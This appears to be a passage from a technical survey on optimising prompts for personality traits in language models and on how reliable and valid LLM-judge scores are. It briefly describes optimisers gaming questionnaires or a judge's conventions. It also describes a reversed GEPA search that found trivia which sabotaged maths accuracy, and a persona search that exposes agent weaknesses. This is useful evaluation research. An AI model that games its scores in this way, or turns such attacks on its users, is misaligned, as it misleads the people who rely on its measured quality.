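OPRO keeps a record of earlier profiles, so a developer who wants a moderate strength of a trait can go back to one from halfway through the search. Dai and colleagues found that this suits openness, extraversion and neuroticism, whose scores rose roughly in a straight line. Scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness rose quickly and then levelled off, so there are few intermediate profiles to choose from.

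The evidence for this kind of control is limited. The curves show the average of eight profiles at each step, smoothed over neighbouring steps, and a single profile may lie well above or below them. The character also changes between steps, so a developer who stops early gets a different person, who may not be a milder version of the final one. GPT-4o's summaries for extraversion describe an event coordinator planning her first wedding at step 6, the host of a masquerade ball at step 16, and someone whose back-garden party brings the neighbours together at step 24.

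Large models may also respond to an adverb in the prompt. The researchers told Gemma 3 27B to be an assistant with a given trait, qualified by "a bit", no adverb, or "very". Across these three prompts, the extraversion score rose from 0.719 to 0.784 to 0.898. The openness score fell from 0.559 to 0.479 and then rose to 0.554, so the method isn't reliable for every trait.

A more direct approach is to make the desired strength the target. *Persona Dosing* (2026) asks for trait scores of 20, 40, 60 or 80 out of 100 from a GPT-4.1-mini judge. It steers the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, using ten questions per trait for calibration and ten others for testing. A prompt search could use the same idea by keeping the prompts whose average is closest to the requested score:

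$$Q^* = \arg\min_Q \; |\bar{s}(Q) - r|$$

Here $r$ is the score the developer wants and $\bar{s}(Q)$ is the average score under prompt $Q$. With $r = 4$ on the candour scale, a prompt that averages 4.1 would beat one that averages 4.8. The developer should also check that the average doesn't come from a mix of fives and ones.

### IROTE and superficial elicitation

Profile-LLM used a test to guide the search and similar tests to check the result. *IROTE* raises the concern that a prompt might improve only the test answers, a problem it calls superficial elicitation. A model copies the surface of the examples in its prompt and does well on a questionnaire, but fails to show the trait when the task changes.

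ICDPO is a method that generates several replies and picks the one that the examples in the prompt make most likely. In the researchers' own tests with Mistral 7B, it raised the model's average endorsement of moral values on a questionnaire from 8.00 to 9.43 out of 10, the highest of any method. But when the researchers gave the model openings designed to draw out continuations that break the same values, the violation rate rose from 65.4 per cent without ICDPO to 74.1 per cent with it.

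The remedy in *IROTE* is a short first-person text that the researchers call a self-reflection. The one for extraversion begins "I thrive in lively social settings" and describes feeling energised at crowded events. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people form traits by reflecting on experiences that matter to their identity. A language model has no such experiences, so the theory can suggest the format, but the evidence that it works has to come from the results.

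The search looks for a reflection that is both evocative and compact. Evocative means that the target model's replies show the trait. The formula for this contains an evaluator $q(v \mid y, x)$, which estimates the probability that reply $y$ to question $x$ shows trait $v$:

$$R_{\text{evoke}}(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_e(y_{ij} \mid x_i)\,\log q(v \mid y_{ij}, x_i)$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $M$ is the number of replies sampled for each, and $p_e$ is the probability of a reply when the prompt contains reflection $e$. The logarithm penalises replies that clearly lack the trait. Suppose the evaluator gives two equally likely replies 0.9 and 0.1 under one reflection, and 0.5 each under another. Both pairs average 0.5, but their average logarithms are −1.20 and −0.69, so the second reflection, with its consistent scores, ranks higher.

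Compactness keeps what several candidate reflections have in common and drops the rest. If $e_1$ to $e_K$ are the candidates and $\mathcal{E}$ is all of them joined together, the aim is to maximise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} I(e; e_k) - I(e; \mathcal{E})$$

where $I$ measures how much information two texts share. Consider ten candidates. Information that appears in all ten counts ten times in the sum and is subtracted once, so including it pays. A detail that appears in only one candidate counts once and is subtracted once, so it adds nothing.

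The algorithm alternates between these two aims. GPT-4o first writes ten candidate reflections for the trait. A model generates behaviour that would fit each candidate, merges the candidates into a shorter text, and keeps the version that best accounts for them and their behaviour. The target model then answers each questionnaire item six times with this text in its prompt. An optimiser receives the reflections with their scores, analyses them step by step, and writes new candidates for the next merger. The researchers ran five rounds and limited the reflection's length to 50.

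The implementation is simpler than the formulas. On the questionnaires used for the search, $q$ is a rule that compares the model's numerical rating with the answer expected for the trait and converts the closeness to a score out of 10. The formula also allows $q$ to be a judge that reads free text, but the search didn't use one. GPT-4o was used as a judge only after the search, to rate stories written by the steered models. Some models don't reveal the probability of a text, so the researchers asked a language model to rate from 0 to 10 how likely one text was given another.

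The most useful comparison is with EvoPrompt, which improves prompts by mutating and recombining them. The researchers gave EvoPrompt the same evaluator, starting reflections and five rounds, so the main difference is how each method writes new candidates. For the Big Five, they tested both methods on BFI-2, a newer questionnaire that the search had not used, and on 100 short stories written from given words.

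| Target model | Test | No reflection | EvoPrompt | IROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BFI-2 (out of 10) | 6.78 | 8.47 | 8.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stories (1–5) | 3.11 | 4.23 | 4.36 |
| Mistral 7B | BFI-2 (out of 10) | 6.22 | 7.97 | 8.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Stories (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.27 | 4.45 |
| GPT-4o | BFI-2 (out of 10) | 6.94 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| GPT-4o | Stories (1–5) | 3.56 | 4.59 | 4.63 |

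IROTE scores higher than EvoPrompt on the stories in every comparison, by 0.04 to 0.18 points. But both methods score far above the unsteered model, and EvoPrompt has no compactness objective, so IROTE's special design explains only a small part of the improvement. The more important finding is that a search guided by questionnaire ratings can produce a prompt that also changes how a model writes stories.

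Results on other traits were more mixed. On controversial questions, Mistral 7B expressed the target value in 56.6 per cent of cases under IROTE and 46.2 per cent under EvoPrompt. For GPT-4o, EvoPrompt did slightly better on the moral continuations, with violations in 45.7 per cent of cases compared with 47.1 per cent under IROTE.

A prompt for an assistant also has to keep working as the conversation continues. The researchers placed the reflection at the start of a chat, had Qwen 2.5 7B answer up to ten unrelated exam questions, and then repeated the BFI-2. The scores fluctuated for every method, but *IROTE* stayed ahead of EvoPrompt and one other method. Longer reflections did not reliably help, which the researchers attribute to irrelevant detail.

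### What a comment adds to a number

Profile-LLM and IROTE both give the optimiser scores without any explanation of them. In the candour example, the optimiser would learn that prompt F averages 4.4. It would not learn that F's reply about the café scored only 3, or why. A judge could write the following comment:

> The reply warns that 200 customers a day may be optimistic, but never explains what fewer customers would mean for the user's savings.

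This comment identifies the question that went badly, the relevant part of the reply, and what was missing. The optimiser can then add an instruction to explain the consequences a problem would have for the user. With only the average, it would have to find that instruction by chance and then check whether the score rose.

Separate scores for each question would provide part of this information without any writing. They would show that the reply to the café question scored poorly, but not whether it was too vague, too harsh or too kind.

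TextGrad, a well-known method, uses comments to improve a prompt. *PersonaAgent* (2025), which uses TextGrad to fit an assistant to one user's preferences, describes the steps. The target model answers a question, and a second call to a language model criticises the answer according to the developer's instructions. A third call receives the exchange and the criticism and explains how to improve the prompt, and a final call rewrites it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier method, ProTeGi, which criticises the prompt itself and then edits it to remove the fault.

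Developers of these methods call the criticism a textual gradient because it gives a direction for changing the prompt. The name is too strong, since the criticism is only a suggestion and may be wrong. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that such methods often improve performance, but that the comparison with gradients doesn't accurately explain how they behave. A rewritten prompt therefore needs a new score before it replaces the original.

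### GEPA and the evidence for written feedback

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined comments and scores in one search. Their evaluator returns a number together with text, such as the error messages from a failed program or the parts of a rubric that a reply didn't meet. One round works as follows:

1. The program selects an existing prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks.
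2. A language model reads the prompt, the target model's work, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt.
3. The new prompt runs on the same batch. If it scores no better than its parent, the program discards it.
4. If it scores better, the program tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

The selection rule in the first step keeps prompts that are good at different things. A prompt stays in the pool if it has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Prompts that lead on more tasks are more likely to be selected. In a search for candour, one prompt might produce the most candid replies about business plans and another the most candid replies about poetry. Ranking by overall average could eliminate the poetry prompt before the optimiser had learned anything from it.

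Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six sets of tasks, including mathematics, following instructions, and protecting private information. With GPT-4.1 mini as the target, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2. TextGrad reached 59.1, and MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.7. On a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 and reinforcement learning on the weights averaged 48.9, even though reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs per task and GEPA used at most about 7,000.

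These results don't show how much the comments contributed. TextGrad also uses written criticism and did barely better than MIPROv2. In a separate comparison on Qwen3 8B, the researchers kept the comments and changed only GEPA's rule for selecting prompts. Always building on the best prompt gained 6.1 points over the starting prompt, and GEPA's own rule gained 12.4, so about half of the improvement depended on selection. A direct test would run the same search with and without the comments.

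The tasks also had clearer standards of success than a trait does. An error message about a missing bracket identifies a real fault, whereas a judge's comment that a reply "lacks warmth" is another judgment from the model that gave the score, and it may not describe what caused the score.

A later experiment shows that an optimiser can use reliable feedback to learn the answer format a scorer expects. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applied GEPA to a DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems and raised the share of exact matches from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. The new prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. Some of the gain therefore came from correct answers that had previously failed to match the key because of their format. This helped anyone who needed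 that format, but it didn't make the model better at mathematics. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so we don't know how much another run would differ.

With a trait judge, the optimiser could learn the judge's conventions in the same way, and it would learn them faster if the judge also wrote comments. If the judge keeps praising replies that open with the bad news, the optimiser may soon rewrite the prompt to require this of every reply, whether or not users find it more candid.

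Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the reward to search for harmless-looking text that made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. Adding trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut the success rate on a set of competition problems from 76 to 10 per cent, even though the prompt still described the task correctly. The loop optimises only the score, and it can produce wording that a person would be unlikely to try.

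### Comments on a persona

Feedback on a personality needs to be more specific than "be more extraverted". *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) offers useful questions, although its method is meant to make an agent answer as a particular person would. A model compares the agent's answer with the person's own and lists which traits the description misses or gets wrong. It then identifies which sections need to change and checks whether a suggested change would conflict with another section. The person approves the changes before the model rewrites anything.

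Checking for conflicts matters for candour too. A comment on one reply may lead to the instruction "always state the biggest risk first", and a comment on another to "begin by answering the question". Each fixes the reply it was written for, but together they give the target model contradictory instructions.

Several systems from 2026 come close to putting a personality judge and its comments inside a prompt search, but they pursue other goals:

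- *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) evolves personas for simulated users, who serve to test other AI agents. A model writes up to 300 words on how the users' behaviour led to the scores, including moments when a user contradicted the assigned persona. The aim is a realistic user, with no single trait to maximise.
- *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) rewrites personas for creative tasks. Its optimiser sees criticism of the current persona next to examples of high-scoring ones, which combines TextGrad's kind of feedback with OPRO's. The aim is variety.
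- *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) searches for user personas that expose weaknesses in an agent, so a persona does well when the agent does badly.

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) evaluates something closer to a named trait. A critic compares a reply with a short persona card, such as one specifying plain, brief answers. Its written feedback goes to a teacher model, and a separate field records whether the reply needs any change. The system logs the critic's overall judgement but doesn't pass it to the teacher. However, the system uses this feedback to train the assistant's weights, not to rewrite a prompt.

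A critic can also improve a single reply instead of the prompt. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), a critic compares a draft with a user's profile and comments on tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and topic. The model then revises the draft, and the gains level off after three to five rounds. This suits a long document, but in a chat the user would have to wait for the extra rounds before each reply. A refined prompt takes more work to develop but then works without further criticism.

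A developer could use these parts to search for a prompt that makes a model more candid. The judge would give each reply a score and a comment, the optimiser would read both, and the scores alone would decide which prompts to keep. The developer would need to divide the questions into separate sets, because comments on the café plan can lead to a prompt full of advice about rent. The search for revealing user personas uses three sets of tasks, one for writing new personas, one for ranking them and one for the final test. With the same division, advice about rent would help a prompt only if it also improved replies to questions the optimiser had not been given.

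## How repeatable are trait scores?

Suppose the developer measures prompts D and F a second time and changes nothing. F averaged 4.4 for candour before and now averages 4.2, while D rises from 4.2 to 4.3. The search would have preferred F on the first day and D on the second. Scores can move like this for several reasons, and the developer can test for each one by varying a single part of the measurement:

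| Source of variation | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The target model's sampling | Generate new replies to the same questions |
| The choice of questions | Use another set of similar questions |
| The judge's own randomness | Have the judge score the same replies again |
| The wording and scale of the rubric | Rephrase the rubric without changing its meaning |
| The order of items | Shuffle the questionnaire, or swap the two replies in a comparison |
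| The choice of judge | Give the same replies and rubric to another model |

The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) distinguishes an unstable instrument from a subject that behaves randomly. If the assistant answers the café question candidly on Monday and evasively on Tuesday, the variation is part of the assistant's behavior, and users will get both kinds of reply. Variation that comes from the judge or the rubric is only measurement error.

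### Measures of agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their level. If one judge scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though the judges never give the same reply the same score. One version of the intraclass correlation treats this constant gap as error, and it is 0.67 for these scores.

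For labels such as "candid" and "not candid", the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each judge calls 90 per cent of replies candid. Two judges who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree on 82 per cent of replies ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). If the real judges agree on 90 per cent, kappa is only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this idea to more than two sets of ratings.

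The right measure of repeatability depends on the developer's goal. Correlation between repeated scores is enough for maximising candour, because the developer only needs to rank the prompts correctly. Aiming for an average score of exactly 4 also requires the scores to stay at about the same level when the evaluation is repeated.

### Replies, questions and the judge's randomness

Trait scores averaged over many replies can be fairly steady from one run to the next. *PERSONA* reports one set of steering experiments with three runs per condition. The 95 per cent confidence intervals around the averages were between ±0.9 and ±1.6 points on a 100-point scale.

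The choice of questions can matter more. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language-model judges gave to 42 systems, each pairing a model with a prompt configuration. On questions from two chatbot tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between the systems accounted for only 4.1 to 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores. Much of the rest doesn't harm a comparison if every prompt is tested on the same questions, because a question that draws low scores from every system then lowers all the averages equally. The variation that does harm a comparison comes from the interaction between prompts and questions, when one prompt happens to suit the chosen questions better than another.

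Some questions also separate systems far better than others. In a pilot with 15 systems, Anand kept only the questions on which a separate judge's scores differed most between systems, and the variance between systems rose from 0.0027 to 0.6958. The two sets of questions were different sizes, so the exact ratio means little, but the increase is consistent with the earlier problem that some questions give systems no chance to show candour.

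Studies of the judge's own randomness disagree widely:

- *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same replies 50 times. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which means that 42 and 23 per cent of the variation was noise.
- *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on MT-Bench. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.265 for Llama 3.1 to 0.563 for Qwen 3, well below the 0.8 that the researchers wanted. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases.
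- *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found Fleiss' kappas of 0.886 to 0.969 for repeated calls, so averaging the calls had little to offer.

The last study used one criterion per call, which may explain part of the difference. A judge is less likely to change its answer between calls when asked whether a reply questions the customer figure than when asked to rate how candid the reply is from 1 to 5.

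Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, explains another part of the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1. But a low temperature can hide uncertainty, because a judge that is almost evenly split between 3 and 4 will give the same score every time at temperature 0. The probability-weighted score in the persona vectors pipeline would reflect the split better, coming out near 3.5.

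Anyone who tests a judge by repeating calls should check that each call produces a new answer. In Anand's first attempt, the service that passed requests to the models had stored their earlier answers and returned exact copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. Without a check of the response identifiers, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

### Wording, scale and order

Calling a judge repeatedly cannot show how much its score depends on the rubric's phrasing, because the developer has chosen one phrasing and every call uses it (*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, 2026).

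Rewording the rubric or prompt has had uneven effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays and ranked the models from harshest to most lenient. Paraphrasing the rubric left the ranking mostly intact for Portuguese essays (Kendall rank correlation of 0.89) but not for English ones (0.56). In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the sources of uncertainty in an average safety score. Prompt wording alone contributed less than 0.5 per cent, while the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4 per cent. New wording can therefore raise some judges' scores and lower others' even if it barely changes the overall average.

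A better protocol can improve reliability at no extra cost per call. Anand compared a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply reference answers. On the same questions, the share of score variation due to the systems rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per cent, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. The instructions, scale and reference answers changed together, so it isn't clear which helped.

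More explicit rules don't guarantee agreement, however. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven models to count specific items such as names, dates and sums of money in company executives' answers to analysts, and to divide the count by the number of words. This was the most precisely defined of their 13 measures, but it had the lowest average correlation between models, at 0.23. The texts averaged about 3,900 words, and language models are often poor at counting over that length, so they may fail to apply even a precise rule correctly.

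The effect of statement order on scores is clearest for questionnaires. When Dai and colleagues shuffled the MPI statements 15 times for Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation averaged 0.439 points across traits, ranging from 0.349 for agreeableness to 0.554 for neuroticism. Averaging over 15 orders reduces the typical error to about $0.439/\sqrt{15} = 0.11$, and the error in a difference between two such averages is about 0.16. On the three traits where the optimised profiles came second on this test, they trailed by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.11. If the steered model is as sensitive to order as the unsteered one, a different set of orders could easily have put the optimised profiles first on those traits.

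*CAPE* (2025) compared asking questions in random order, grouped by trait, and in a fixed rotation through the traits. The trait profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, while those of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash shifted considerably, especially when questions on the same trait were grouped together.

Order also affects comparisons between two replies. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its reply first, which is larger than the typical improvement reported in published papers on such tests. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this.

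### A different judge

Judges can differ greatly in severity. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 models graded the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest 189 points below. Differences between judges in overall severity made up 16.7 per cent of the variation, and their disagreements over particular essays another 14.3 per cent. Differences between repeat scores from the same judge on the same essay made up only 7.8 per cent.

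A harsh judge marks every prompt down, so severity alone doesn't mislead a search that uses one judge throughout. It can mislead the search if the judge changes halfway, even if the only change is a provider's update. When Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. A prompt scored after the update would have looked much worse than an equally good one scored before it. Scoring the same 20 essays under the old and new versions was enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study.

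A more serious problem for a search is a judge that favours one prompt's style over another's. Applied to prompts instead of whole systems, Anand's formula for the error in comparing them is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{pq}^2}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma_{pj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{pqj}^2}{n_q n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_q n_j n_r}$$

where $n_q$, $n_j$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of questions, judges and repeats. The numerators are variances. $\sigma_{pq}^2$ measures how much the differences between prompts depend on the question, $\sigma_{pj}^2$ how much they depend on the judge, and $\sigma_{pqj}^2$ how much they depend on the combination of both. $\sigma_e^2$ is the noise between repeats.

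More questions shrink every term except $\sigma_{pj}^2/n_j$. With a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling, however many questions the developer adds:

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pj}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts. On MT-Bench questions with the general rubric, the ceiling was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 for the six current models alone. The ceiling rose to 0.986 when judges compared pairs of replies instead of scoring each reply separately.

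How much judges differ also depends on what they are measuring. On Boustanifar and Mansouri's 13 measures, the scores of models from seven companies had an average rank correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. Candour is probably closer to integrity than to sentiment, since a judge has to decide what the speaker ought to have said. Restricting the comparison to texts where both models reported high confidence didn't improve agreement.

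The evidence on personality looks better at first. *PERSONA* steered a model towards ten traits at four strengths each and had GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same replies from 0 to 100. Across the 40 conditions, the three judges' averages never differed by more than 3.4 points. The largest gap was for "inventive" under negative steering, where the averages were 42.3, 40.1 and 43.5. Under the strongest positive steering, the averages for the same trait were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8.

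These figures are averages over many replies, so two judges could disagree about every reply and still arrive at the same average. The paper compares two of the judges with human experts on individual replies, but it doesn't report how well the three judges agreed with one another at that level. The steering also produced very large differences, such as a rise from 23 to 98 for "outgoing", which any competent judge should notice. A disagreement of 1 to 3 points is substantial when comparing the much smaller gaps in a prompt search. All three judges worked from the same rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric describes the right trait.

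### How noise becomes a false gain

Suppose that scores for single replies have a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale, and the developer tests each prompt on 25 replies. The standard error, the typical error in an average, is

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{25}} = 3$$

An error of 3 points is tolerable when scoring one prompt, but it is a problem when a developer picks the highest-scoring of 200. The largest of 200 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.75 on average, so even if all 200 prompts were equally good, the top one would look about $2.75 \times 3 \approx 8$ points better than it is.

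More replies per prompt reduce the illusion slowly:

| Replies per prompt | Standard error | False gain of the best of 200 | Replies in the whole search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 80,000 |

It takes much less compute to run the search with 25 replies per prompt and then score the winner again on 400 new replies, preferably to new questions. Re-scoring the winner removes the false gain on average. If the developer instead re-scores ten finalists and picks the best, a smaller false gain returns, about 2.3 points with 100 new replies per finalist if all ten are equally good.

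Real searches include some better prompts, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that isn't. In its simplest form, with independent errors, it is

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{e^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \sqrt{s^2 + e^2} \times \kappa_K$$

where $s$ is the spread of the prompts' true quality, $e$ is the standard error, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected largest of $K$ standard normal draws (not the kappa that measures agreement). If $s$ and $e$ are both 3 points, the best of 200 prompts will score about 11.7 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead will be real.

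Hu and Tang also measured false gains in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying short texts and solving maths problems. The loops kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of examples, and the researchers checked the results on 600 others. The final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of new proposals were real improvements, so many of the later apparent gains came from luck.

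GEPA, which combines scores with written comments, had the same problem in the researchers' tests. With 16 validation examples, the measured improvement at sorting bank customers' messages was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2. When the researchers started GEPA from an already strong prompt, the measured improvement was 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1. A developer with twenty candour questions has a sample much closer in size to 16 than to 256.

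Stricter rules for accepting a new prompt did not help over whole runs. Scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 unused examples removed the average overstatement in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement. These tasks had right and wrong answers, so the exact figures won't carry over to a trait judge, which gives finer scores but adds its own noise.

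### What averaging several judges buys

If several judges score the same replies, some of their individual errors cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ judges whose scores correlate at $r$:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Three judges whose scores correlate at 0.5 give a combined reliability of $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and nine give 0.90. Three judges would reach only about 0.59 if their scores correlated at 0.32, as Boustanifar and Mansouri found for integrity. The formula assumes that the judges are equally good and that every pair correlates equally.

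Adding a second judge often improves reliability more than adding questions. Using MT-Bench's own protocol, Anand found that two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. But averaging across judges makes the ranking of texts reliable more easily than the score levels. When Boustanifar and Mansouri averaged the scores of seven models, the rankings had a reliability of at least 0.8 on ten of the 13 measures, but the score levels did on only five. A developer aiming for a fixed candour score should therefore use the same panel of judges throughout.

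Averaging does nothing about an error that all the judges share. Write judge $j$'s score for a reply as $t + b + e_j$, where $t$ is the trait, $b$ is a shared bias and $e_j$ is the judge's own error. The average is

$$\bar{x} = t + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. If every judge adds 10 points for the phrase "to be honest", the average also rises by 10 points. This shared bias also makes the judges' scores rise and fall together, which increases $r$ and makes the panel look more reliable.

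Shared errors are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. The number of independent judges who would provide as much information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

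where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between errors. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weights judges, which were worth 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

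Kohli's formula has the same denominator as Spearman-Brown, but a high correlation has the opposite meaning. Spearman-Brown counts all agreement between judges as signal, whereas Kohli's formula counts only their shared mistakes, which can't be identified without the correct answers. There are no known correct scores for candour, so a correlation of 0.5 between judges could come from the candour in the replies or from a shared preference for blunt phrasing.

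## Does a high score mean that the trait is there?

Psychologists have no correct scores for traits such as anxiety either, but they have developed ways to test a measure without them.

### Construct validity

An employer who hires people using a manual skills test can check it later by seeing whether the high scorers do better work. A teacher can check that a spelling test is a fair sample of the words the class had to learn. Neither check works for a test of anxiety, because no single behaviour defines anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that researchers assume people have and expect to affect test performance. Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of that construct.

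Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose. More results help to separate the two explanations. Only anxiety fits all the other results in the example: the test correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of the students' tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values.

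The developer can reason about candour in the same way. If prompt F makes the assistant candid, the assistant should point out a flaw planted in a user's plan more often than it does under draft A, but still approve of a sound plan. Its score shouldn't go up when someone adds insults to its replies. A judge that merely rewards bluntness would raise the score for the insults, and might also favour an assistant that criticises sound plans.

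Cronbach and Meehl warn against treating human ratings as the correct answer. In another of their examples, a psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings to check whether patients who count the dots in a test figure are compulsively rigid. The psychiatrist had called one easy-going patient rigid partly because the man had straightened a desk blotter, which is no better a sample of rigidity than counting dots. A person who rates a chatbot's replies for candour is in much the same position as the psychiatrist.

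An imperfect standard can still be a useful starting point. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch, but came to trust it more than touch because its readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. A candour rubric could improve on casual human ratings in the same way.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validation, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. A developer may therefore borrow a published questionnaire that nobody has properly validated for people, let alone for language models.

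### A table for candour and warmth

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a practical procedure for validating trait measures. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every set of scores with every other. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity). Measures of different traits should not agree merely because they share a method (discriminant validity).

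Suppose an LLM judge and a group of human raters each score the same 200 replies for candour and for warmth. The correlations below are invented. The figures in brackets are the reliabilities of the four sets of scores.

| | Judge: candour | Judge: warmth | Humans: candour | Humans: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: candour | (0.85) | | | |
| Judge: warmth | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Humans: candour | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.75) | |
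| Humans: warmth | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.80) |

The judge and the humans agree moderately, at 0.45 on candour and 0.50 on warmth. But the judge's scores for the two traits correlate at 0.70, while the humans' ratings correlate at only 0.10. The judge seems to give warm replies extra points for candour, a halo effect in which one good impression raises every score. If the developer had measured only candour, this problem would not have shown and the judge would have looked acceptable.

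Random error lowers all of these correlations, and a standard formula estimates what they would be without it:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. The correction raises the judge's agreement with humans on candour from 0.45 to 0.56, and the correlation between the judge's candour and warmth scores from 0.70 to 0.81. The judge's candour score is therefore more closely related to its warmth score than to human ratings of candour, so an optimiser could raise it by making the replies friendlier.

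The human ratings in the table may also be biased. If the raters assume that candid people are cold, that would lower the correlation between their warmth and candor ratings. To find out, the developer could write some replies that are warm but evasive and others that are cold but candid. A judge with a halo effect would overrate the candor of the warm but evasive replies, while raters with the opposite bias would underrate any reply that was both warm and candid.

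### Questionnaires checked against other questionnaires

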